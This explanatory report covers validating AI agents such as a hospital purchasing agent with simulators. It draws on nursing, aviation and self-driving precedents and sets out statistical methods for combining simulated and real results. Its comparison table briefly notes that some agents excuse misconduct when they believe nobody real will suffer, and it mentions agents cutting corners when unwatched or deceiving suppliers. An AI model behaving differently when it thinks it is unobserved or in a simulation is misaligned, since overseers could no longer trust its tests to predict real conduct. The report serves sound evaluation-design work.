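The researchers would fix each agent's model version, harness and instructions, and give it the same access to human help in the simulator and on the real machines. They would run each agent in the simulator on many seeds and publish their forecasts before the real machines opened. Each model would then manage several machines for a month at a time, with customers and shop staff unaware of which model was in charge. Each month should begin with the same stock and cash, so that one agent doesn't inherit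 another's mistakes. The models would run in random order because customers change, as Anthropic's staff did when they tired of asking for discounts.

For the ranking, the number of models matters more than the number of simulated runs. If the true correlation between simulated and real results were 0.8, about ten models would give an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, provided that luck played no part in either. But luck weakens the correlation that researchers observe:

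*r*_observed = *r*_true × √(*R*_sim × *R*_real)

Here *R* is reliability, the share of the variation between models' average results that comes from lasting differences rather than chance. If *R* is 0.8 in the simulator and 0.5 on the real machines, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.51, and the study would need about 30 models. Running each model for three months in real operation would take 90 machine-months, or nine months with ten machines. Most of the models would be out of date by then, but the result would still show how far to trust the simulator for the next model, unless that model were very different from the 30 before it.

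The simulator should also have to outperform a simpler method. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so a general capability index might rank the 30 models just as well. Overall, OpenAI's simulation failed to outperform a similarly simple forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rates.

Checking a predicted failure rate takes more real decisions than checking a predicted ranking. Suppose the simulator predicts that a hospital's purchasing agent will make a serious mistake in 2 per cent of its decisions, and the agent makes four in its first 200. The observed rate is also 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, so the forecast could easily be half or twice the true rate. The researchers would have to pool decisions from many hospitals or restrict this part of the study to common, less serious mistakes.

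To test whether the simulator can predict new failures, the researchers would list every type of failure they had seen in it before starting the real trial. The list would need enough detail to separate unsold napkins from uncookable eggs, rather than putting both under "poor stock management". People who hadn't seen the list would then describe the failures in the real trial, and others would count how many of those failures were on the list. The researchers should also report how many listed failures never happened, because a long enough list will include almost any failure.

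## When have other fields let simulators replace experience?

Nobody has run such a study on AI managers, but some professions have already had to decide how much real experience simulation can replace. US nursing schools, which were competing for places on hospital wards, asked regulators to let students spend some of their clinical hours in a simulation laboratory instead.

### Nurses who trained on manikins

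*The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014) tested whether simulation could replace experience in nurse training. The researchers, working for the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, randomly assigned 847 students at ten schools to three groups, followed them through two years of training, and surveyed them and their managers during their first six months at work. In a typical simulated session, two students treated a computerised manikin or an actor for 15 to 30 minutes while others watched, then trained staff led a discussion.

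| | Control group (at most 10% of hours simulated) | 25% simulated | 50% simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 268 | 293 | 286 |
| Students who finished | 218 | 236 | 212 |
| Final knowledge test | 69.1% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| Passed the licensing exam first time | 88.4% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Instructors' overall rating at graduation (1–10) | 8.20 | 8.29 | 8.34 |
| Managers' overall rating after six months (1–10) | 8.60 | 8.37 | 8.55 |
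| Had run a shift as charge nurse within six months | 20.5% | 13.2% | 4.8% |

None of the differences in test results or overall ratings was statistically significant, and Hayden and colleagues conclude that good simulation can replace up to half of clinical hours. The managers' ratings support this fairly well. The 50 per cent group scored 0.05 points below the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.45 below to 0.35 above. The exam results are less conclusive because they are compatible with anything from a 7.5-point drop in the pass rate to a 4.9-point rise.

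The ratings also have weaknesses. Instructors and managers could know which group a nurse had been in. Graduates had to forward the survey to their own managers, so weaker nurses may not have sent it. Only 242 managers' ratings at six months were usable. Nineteen per cent of students in the 50 per cent group withdrew, compared with 9 per cent of the control group.

Only the last row of the table records how much responsibility employers gave the nurses, and there the difference was significant (*p* = 0.005). The difference may have nothing to do with simulation, since Hayden and colleagues couldn't adjust for differences between workplaces and made many comparisons. But a regulator who cared about judgement would want to investigate it.

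The trial tested simulation as a way of teaching, so even a sound result doesn't answer the hospital's question. Instructors also scored students in the laboratory, but the researchers used those scores only to monitor progress and measured the outcome on real wards. The published comparison therefore doesn't show whether students who did well with the manikin also did well with patients, which is the kind of evidence someone testing a purchasing agent needs. Every student also spent at least half of the clinical hours with real patients.

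### What a flight simulator may replace

Airlines rely on simulators much more heavily. An experienced airline pilot can learn to fly a new type of airliner and pass the test for it entirely in a top-grade simulator, which American regulators call Level D. The pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may then carry passengers, with a training captain in the other seat.

Regulators accept this because they can check how the simulator responds. Test pilots fly set manoeuvres in the real aircraft while instruments record the control movements and the aircraft's response. The simulator's operator then feeds the same control movements into the simulator and compares the results. In a normal landing, for example, American rules require the simulated airspeed to stay within 3 knots of the recorded airspeed. Inspectors also fly the simulator, and the operator has to keep repeating the tests for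 as long as the simulator is in service.

The flight data come from manoeuvres that the pilots made on purpose, but a hospital's purchasing records don't come from experiments. A simulator can therefore match the records and still respond wrongly, as with the large glove orders that staff placed mostly during shortages. To get data as good as an aircraft manufacturer's, the hospital would have to experiment, for instance by randomly choosing which of two suppliers receives each small order.

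Certification also applies only to conditions that the flight data cover. Until 2016, American standards didn't include tests of how a simulator behaves in a full stall, when the wings lose much of their lift.

An accurate simulator can also teach something false if the exercise is badly designed. In November 2001 an American Airlines Airbus crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after its first officer's rudder movements tore off the tail fin. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2004 report found that the airline's simulator training could have contributed. In one exercise, the simulator briefly suppressed the effect of the pilot's controls so that the aircraft would roll far enough for the pilot to practise a recovery. Pilots could have learned from this that turbulence behind another aircraft requires large, aggressive control movements.

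Simulators replace far less of a pilot's general experience. An American airline transport licence normally requires 1,500 hours of flying, and at most 100 of them may come from simulators. Regulators let pilots learn the procedures for one aircraft in a simulator, but don't let simulator time replace the years in which pilots learn when to delay a flight or turn back. It is debatable whether those hours improve judgement much, since European airlines hire first officers with far fewer.

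### How far must a car drive to prove that it is safe?

Developers of self-driving cars can't wait for experience to accumulate, because fatal crashes are so rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it would need 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

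That test is also very hard to pass, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average in 275 million miles and have only a 5 per cent chance of causing none. Estimating the fleet's death rate from the deaths that occur makes more sense. If the fleet causes *k* deaths, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96/√*k* times the estimate. A margin of 20 per cent requires *k* = (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

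At the time, Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. That is too few to measure the death rate precisely, but enough for the injury rate, because injuries are about 70 times as common.

Kalra and Paddock treat the car's mileage as the only evidence of its safety. A safety researcher objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that developers take many precautions that justify some confidence before the car reaches the road, so driving only has to add to that confidence. But the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the answer depends heavily on the developer's initial confidence.

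### Staging dangerous events and reweighting them

Simulated miles are cheap, but an accurate simulation of ordinary traffic would contain as few crashes as real traffic. Testers therefore make dangerous events more common and then correct for having done so, a method called importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the real frequency of a situation *x*, *q*(*x*) its frequency in the test and *c*(*x*) the chance that the car crashes in it. The real crash rate is

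Σ *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *c*(*x*)

The right-hand side is an average over the test situations, in which each crash counts for *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a crash.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one mile out of 10,000, and the car crashes in one out of 100 of those cases and never otherwise. The car crashes once in a million miles, so a tester who wants 96 crashes has to simulate 96 million miles. If the simulator stages a cut-in every second mile, the car crashes once in 200 miles, and 96 crashes take only 19,200 miles. To correct for the extra cut-ins, each crash counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is 96 × 0.0002/19,200, which is still one in a million miles, but the tester simulates 5,000 times fewer miles to get it.

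The correction is accurate only if *p*(*x*) is. If drivers actually cut in once in 2,000 miles, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and no one could detect the error from the simulated results.

Long runs add another difficulty because the weights multiply. If the simulator doubles the chance of an aggressive move at each of 20 moments and the other driver makes all 20 moves, the run's weight is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A few runs with large weights can then dominate the average. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues dealt with this by interfering only at critical moments. They took normal driving behaviour from recorded traffic and trained the simulated drivers to choose when to do something dangerous, using only the safety-critical parts of the training data. They then drove a real car on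 test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The hospital could stage shortages in the same way, but it knows much less about how often they really happen. Traffic researchers can record thousands of drivers changing lanes, while a hospital may have had one severe glove shortage in 20 years. That record is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one every four years to about one every 800 years, so the hospital's estimate of how often the agent will fail would be just as uncertain. It could still report how often the agent fails *during* a shortage, which needs no reweighting.

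### Governing towns that don't exist

Cars and aircraft obey physics, but the hospital wants to test judgement. The closest precedent comes from psychology. In the 1970s and 1980s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues had people govern simulated places, now called microworlds. In one study, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a fictional town. In another, players managed Tanaland, a fictional region of East Africa. Many improved medical care and the food supply, but the population grew and later suffered famine.

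Dörner's *The Logic of Failure* (1996 in English) reports that the better mayors asked more often why things happened, checked their assumptions and stayed with a problem, while the weaker ones jumped from one subject to the next. His group also found that intelligence tests hardly predicted who would govern well, which suggested that microworlds measured something the tests did not.

Other psychologists doubted this. A mayor told to look after the town's well-being has to guess what the researchers will count as success, and a score from a single run is unreliable. Either problem can hide a real relationship with intelligence. Later researchers gave people clear goals and used more reliable scores, and they found a moderate correlation with intelligence.

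There is some evidence that microworld scores predict performance at work. Danner and colleagues (2011) had 158 employees manage Tailorshop, a simulated clothing business, for 12 simulated months. The trend in the company's value was a reliable measure and predicted how the employees' supervisors rated them. Psychologists still disagree about how much such a score adds to an ordinary intelligence test, which is quicker and cheaper. Supervisors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of judgement, because supervisors may judge by outcomes too.

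A correlation found in people may not carry over to AI agents. People who are good at one demanding mental task tend to be good at others, so a score in a simulated clothing business can reflect a general ability that also helps at work. AI agents have a less familiar mixture of abilities. The Stockholm café's agent could arrange permits but bought eggs it couldn't cook, a combination few employers would need to test for in a human manager.

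### Strategy games as an answer key

People can also fail to learn from real experience. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, the psychologist recalls that neither American liberals nor conservatives foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, yet both could explain them afterwards. Conservatives credited Ronald Reagan's pressure on the Soviet Union, while liberals credited the failing Soviet economy. Experience couldn't settle the disagreement, because no one could observe the 1980s without Reagan.

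IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, set up a programme called FOCUS to study this kind of reasoning. Its description, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings*, notes that there was little evidence that the lessons organisations draw from the past are usually right. Hundreds of people predicted how events in complex simulations would have turned out if someone had acted differently, and the researchers, unlike historians, could find out what would have happened. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* reports that the simulations included a pandemic simulator and the strategy game *Civilization V*, in which players build rival civilisations.

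IARPA says in *Intelligence Value*, its summary of the programme, that FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly. It gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It is also unclear whether people who reason better about a game reason better about real history.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a newer test of AI models, offers some evidence on that. It uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the *Civilization* series. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The program then continues the game and scores the forecast. Lee and colleagues can also edit the saved game, say by adding 500 gold to a treasury, and score forecasts of what follows.

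Across 30 models, rankings in the game correlated at 0.43 with rankings on real events. This is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.018), but a model that outranks another in the game could easily forecast real events less well. The game scores correlated about as strongly (0.48) with Epoch AI's general capability index, so they may largely reflect how capable a model is overall.

The models also did badly on long-range forecasts. The average Brier score of nine models (lower is better) rose from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. Answering "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.25. Lee and colleagues write that their test is no substitute for forecasting real events, partly because the game's other civilisations follow fixed rules and don't adapt as human opponents would.

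### What these fields have that AI testing lacks

Simulators have replaced the most experience where four conditions hold, at least roughly. Tests of AI judgement meet them only in part.

| Condition | Where it holds | AI judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Known physics or procedures | Flight, the motion of cars, routine nursing tasks | Holds for stock, invoices and contract terms, but not for how suppliers and patients react |
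| Certified fidelity | Flight simulators | No regulator certifies business simulators, and there is no agreed margin of error |
| Checks against real outcomes | Nurses' work on wards, accident investigations, road miles | Good data on single chat replies, but only a few shops and cafés for long tasks |
| The same conduct in both settings | Driving software, probably; people only in part | Doubtful, since some agents excuse misconduct because nobody real will suffer |

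Pilots always know when they are in a simulator. Airlines accept this because they use simulator tests mainly to check whether a pilot can handle an engine failure. To find out whether the same pilot skips steps on routine flights, they look at data recorded on real flights. A simulator can likewise show that a hospital's purchasing agent is able to compare suppliers properly, but the hospital also needs to know whether the agent will do so when the order is small and nobody is watching.

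AI agents have one advantage over human trainees. A hospital can insist on exactly the model and harness it tested, as long as the developer keeps them available, whereas a nurse may be tired on the ward or forget what she practised last year. The hospital loses this advantage when the developer replaces the model. Aviation regulators can require a new test when a pilot moves to a different type of aircraft, and the types change slowly. The nursing trial took more than two years from the first class to the last survey, and at the recent pace the leading AI model would change many times in that period.

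## How can simulated and real observations be combined?

A hospital can't wait years for thousands of real results from one model, but it could collect a hundred. Simulation can make those hundred more informative if the hospital also simulates the same purchases and measures how closely the simulated and real results agree.

### Making a hundred orders count for more

Suppose the purchasing agent handles 100 real orders and saves an average of $300 an order against budget. The hospital copies the situation before each decision into a simulator, where the agent handles the same orders and saves an average of $500. The hospital then simulates thousands more orders of the same kinds, taken from its past purchase requests, and the average saving over all simulated orders is $460.

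The simulator is clearly too generous. But it also indicates that the 100 real orders were easier than usual, by about $40, so the real average of $300 is probably a little too high. The control-variate estimator corrects for this. If *Y* is the real result of an order and *X* the simulated one, the estimate is

mean(*Y*) − *b* × [mean(paired *X*) − mean(all *X*)]

where *b* is the real difference to expect for each dollar of simulated difference. If *b* is 0.9, the estimate is $300 − 0.9 × $40, or $264.

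A constant simulator bias cancels out. If the simulator adds $200 to every order, both simulated averages rise by $200 and the gap between them is still $40. But the two sets of orders must have the same mixture of situations. If the larger set contains too many shortages, the correction will be wrong.

With enough simulated orders, mean(all *X*) is practically exact, and the variance of the estimate comes only from the *n* paired orders:

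(σ_Y² − 2*br*σ_Xσ_Y + *b*²σ_X²) / *n*

Here σ_Y and σ_X are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and *r* is their correlation. Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives *b* = *r*σ_Y/σ_X, and substituting this back gives a variance of

(1 − *r*²)σ_Y² / *n*

Real data alone would give a variance of σ_Y²/*n*, so *n* paired orders are as informative as *n*/(1 − *r*²) unpaired ones. For example, 100 paired orders are equivalent to about 526 unpaired ones when the correlation *r* is 0.9, but only about 133 when it is 0.5.

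*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also derives the result for a limited number of simulations. With *k* extra simulated orders, *r*² becomes *r*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*).

| Correlation | Worth of 100 real orders with 100 extra simulations | With 900 extra | With unlimited simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 102 | 104 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 132 | 179 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 168 | 369 | 526 |

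The hospital can learn *r* only from real orders. If it has none, there is no mean(*Y*) to correct, and the method gives no estimate. A few orders aren't much better, because a measured correlation of 0.5 from 20 pairs is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.77.

Luck also limits the correlation, as it does in comparisons between models. If chance events such as late lorries cause half the variance in real savings, averaging many runs of each order in a perfect simulator would give a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71. With that correlation, 100 real orders give as precise an estimate as 200 would without the simulator. To do better, a simulator would have to predict which lorries will be late. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) proves a similar limit for programs that learn from real and simulated experience.

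### Results from cars and robots

Luo and colleagues tested the method on self-driving cars, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They estimated how close the car came to other vehicles at intersections. Using 138 real drives, each paired with a simulation, and 781 extra simulations, they got an estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives. The correlation between the paired real and simulated measurements was 0.995, so more simulations would have made the estimate even more precise.

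The method did almost nothing for a four-legged robot, where the correlation was 0.07. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a program that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the robot's instructions. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that matching the improvement without simulation would have taken 38 per cent more real tests, but that figure excludes the 50 pairs used for training. By their formula, 145 pairs in addition to those 50 would match 200 real tests, so the method saves about five tests.

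Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same idea. It combines a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions, and a simulator can supply the predictions. The basic estimate is

mean(all *X*) + mean(*Y* − *X* for the pairs)

For the hospital, this is $460 + ($300 − $500), or $260, the same as the control-variate estimate with *b* set to 1. If real and simulated results vary equally, fixing *b* at 1 helps only when the correlation is above 0.5. A later version, PPI++, therefore sets *b* from the data.

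Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the basic version to robots that pick up objects. With 60 pairs, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 per cent when the correlation was 0.72, by over 20 per cent when it was 0.59, and not at all when it was about −0.05. Under the ideal formula, the reduction is *r*², or 52 per cent at a correlation of 0.72. Part of the shortfall comes from fixing *b*, and part from using wider confidence intervals that are valid even for small samples. They found that ordinary control-variate intervals can be too narrow, because they rely on a variance estimated from the same few pairs.

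A purchasing simulator might well have a lower correlation than these. It would have to predict which orders go well for one agent, which is harder than predicting which of several agents does best overall. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, makes the same distinction and warns that agreement between simulated and real results for the agents tested may not extend to new kinds of agent.

The method also estimates averages, which Luo and colleagues caution can hide the failures that matter most for safety. If none of the 100 real orders ends in a serious failure, the hospital can't calculate a correlation for failures. The rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the rate of such failures, however many orders the agent handles in the simulator.

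### When the real result is years away

The hospital can pair a simulated five-year contract with a real one only after five years. Until then it has early signs, such as the first three months of deliveries. Pairing these with simulated deliveries can make the hospital's estimate of early deliveries more precise, but doesn't show how the contract will end.

Online businesses have a similar problem when they want to know whether a change to their service will keep customers for years. The simplest solution is to multiply the short-run effect by a conversion factor, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls an "autosurrogate". A more careful method, the surrogate index, uses old records to predict the long-run outcome from several early signs and facts known at the start.

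Suppose the hospital's old contracts saved an average of $40,000 over five years if deliveries were punctual in the first three months, and lost an average of $10,000 otherwise. Early deliveries are punctual for 90 per cent of the agent's new contracts and 70 per cent of the human buyers'. The index then predicts an average saving of $35,000 for the agent's contracts (0.9 × $40,000 − 0.1 × $10,000) and $25,000 for the buyers'.

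*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind such a prediction. For the hospital, they are:

1. The agent's contracts and the buyers' contracts didn't differ from the start in ways the hospital hasn't recorded. Assigning contracts to the agent or a buyer at random would ensure this on average.
2. Once the hospital knows the early signs, it makes no further difference to the outcome who chose the supplier.
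3. The same early signs lead to the same outcomes now as they did in the old records.

An AI agent could easily violate the second assumption. In the old records, contracts with punctual suppliers may have gone well because most of those suppliers were financially sound. If the agent imposes heavy penalties for late delivery, weak suppliers will also deliver on time for three months, but some will go bankrupt later. If the agent's punctual contracts really save only $20,000 on average, its overall average saving is $17,000, $8,000 less than the buyers'. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that makes customers use a service more at first but leads more of them to leave later.

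Early signs can still work well in familiar settings. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of Netflix experiments with results after 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time, but the predictions identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that the later results would have justified launching. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index recovered the effect on 18-month revenue after the first month. But choosing actions directly for their effect on revenue in the first one to six months didn't detectably improve on existing practice.

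Eighteen months is still much shorter than five years, and these companies had far more customers than a hospital has suppliers. The hospital should therefore choose early signs, such as the supplier's finances, its reserve stock and complaints from the wards, that cover different ways a contract can fail. It should also keep following the contracts and correct its predictions as each one ends. The simulator can help by showing which early signs preceded late failures, but only if it correctly models how suppliers fail.

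### Giving the agent authority in stages

The hospital could extend the agent's authority gradually as the evidence arrives. The figures below are illustrative, and a hospital would have to set its own based on how much harm a mistake could do.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence for moving forward | Evidence for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Act only in the simulator | Beats a reference policy on new seeds and handles staged shortages | A repeated serious failure rules the agent out, unless the simulator caused it |
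| Advice | Recommend orders to a buyer, who decides | Experienced buyers who don't know the source rate its advice at least as highly as their colleagues' | Recommendations that would have caused serious harm |
| Limited authority | Place cancellable orders of up to $2,000 | 300 orders without a serious mistake, and early signs no worse than for buyers' orders | A serious mistake, deception of a supplier, or results well outside the forecast |
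| Wider use | Sign larger contracts, with a person approving those that are hard to undo | Good results as the longer contracts end | The same failures, or a change in the agent or market |

Simulation is most useful at the start, because it can expose serious faults before anyone depends on the agent. A good simulated result is only enough for the agent to begin advising. While it advises, buyers should write down their own choice before seeing its recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them.

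When the agent and the buyer disagree, the hospital sees the real result of only one choice. If the buyer considers both choices acceptable, the hospital could toss a coin to decide between them. It would then see real results for some of the agent's recommendations without letting the agent act alone, and choosing at random would keep the comparison fair.

If the agent handles 300 orders under limited authority without a serious mistake, and the orders are independent, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. At that rate, losing the full $2,000 on each failure would cost an average of $20 an order. The same record is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a five-year contract, so it should go back to the simulator for tests with larger contracts before its limit rises.

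The hospital should decide in advance what evidence it requires and when it will review that evidence. If it checks every week and promotes the agent after the first good result, a poor agent will eventually pass by luck. Demoting an agent should require less evidence than promoting it, because a mistaken demotion wastes some staff time, while a mistaken promotion could leave a ward without gloves.

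A new model or a major change to the harness requires new simulations and fresh real pairs, because *b* and *r* describe how one particular agent's results compare in the two settings. Until the hospital has those pairs, the new agent should return to advising or to small orders.

The old agent's record can shorten this process. Suppose the hospital gives the new agent 1,000 situations the old agent faced, and the new agent makes the same choice in 950 of them. If the same choice leads to the same result, the two agents' failure rates on those 1,000 decisions can differ by at most 5 percentage points. Buyers can then concentrate on the 50 decisions that differ. This method works better for separate orders than for a long run, where one changed decision can alter all the situations that follow.

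### What engineering standards would ask

Engineers already have standards for deciding when a simulation is credible enough to support an important decision. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends matching the evidence for a simulation to the risk of relying on it. It draws on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Users of V&V 40 first define the question the simulation is meant to answer, then assess how much the decision depends on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be.

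NASA-STD-7009B, the current version of NASA's standard for models and simulations, combines the same two considerations in a grid, with five levels for each (NASA, 2024). If a wrong glove contract could have "significant" consequences and the simulator is the only evidence, the decision falls in the red area, where the standard should apply in full. With some real observations of the agent, the simulator's influence could drop to "minor" and the decision would move to yellow, where managers decide how much of the standard to apply. With ample real observations, it would move to green. Real observations therefore reduce how much the hospital has to prove about its simulator.

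The table applies the main requirements to an AI purchasing manager.

| Requirement | What the hospital might record |
|---|---|
| Intended use | To decide whether the agent may sign one-year glove contracts of up to $50,000 |
| Acceptance criteria | Simulated late deliveries within 2 percentage points of the real rate; a correlation of at least 0.5 across 100 paired orders |
| Validation | Comparison with real deliveries, prices and supplier replies that the designers didn't use to build the simulator |
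| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Results with forgiving and unforgiving suppliers, and with common and rare shortages |
| Permitted use | No conclusions about medicines, five-year contracts or suppliers outside the tested range |
| Changes | New checks after a change in the agent, the simulator or the supply market |

NASA rates a simulation's validation from 0 to 4. Level 2 requires important results to match data from a similar system, and level 3 requires key results to match the real system in a representative environment. A purchasing simulator might reach level 3 for delivery times but only level 1 for suppliers' loyalty, meaning that the concept is sound but hasn't been compared with data. NASA warns against combining its ratings of different factors, such as data quality and validation, into one score. The hospital should also avoid averaging the simulator's strengths and weaknesses,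 because accurate delivery times can't make up for simulated suppliers who believe every promise.

These standards need some adapting for tests of AI judgement. The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. It excludes standalone AI models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. In January 2025, the FDA published separate draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about medicines. Orrick's *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the draft proposes seven steps and again matches the evidence to the risk and the specific use. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026) records that the guidance was still a non-binding draft in October 2026.

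NASA (2026) added advice on AI to the handbook for its standard. Under this advice, the standard should usually apply when an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, but it may be less applicable to chatbots that only help with the work. By that reasoning, a language model that plays glove suppliers should meet the standard, because it predicts how real suppliers would respond. NASA also wants testers to check such models against data they weren't trained on, which is difficult when a developer keeps its training data secret. The hospital's unpublished emails with suppliers would be good data to start with.
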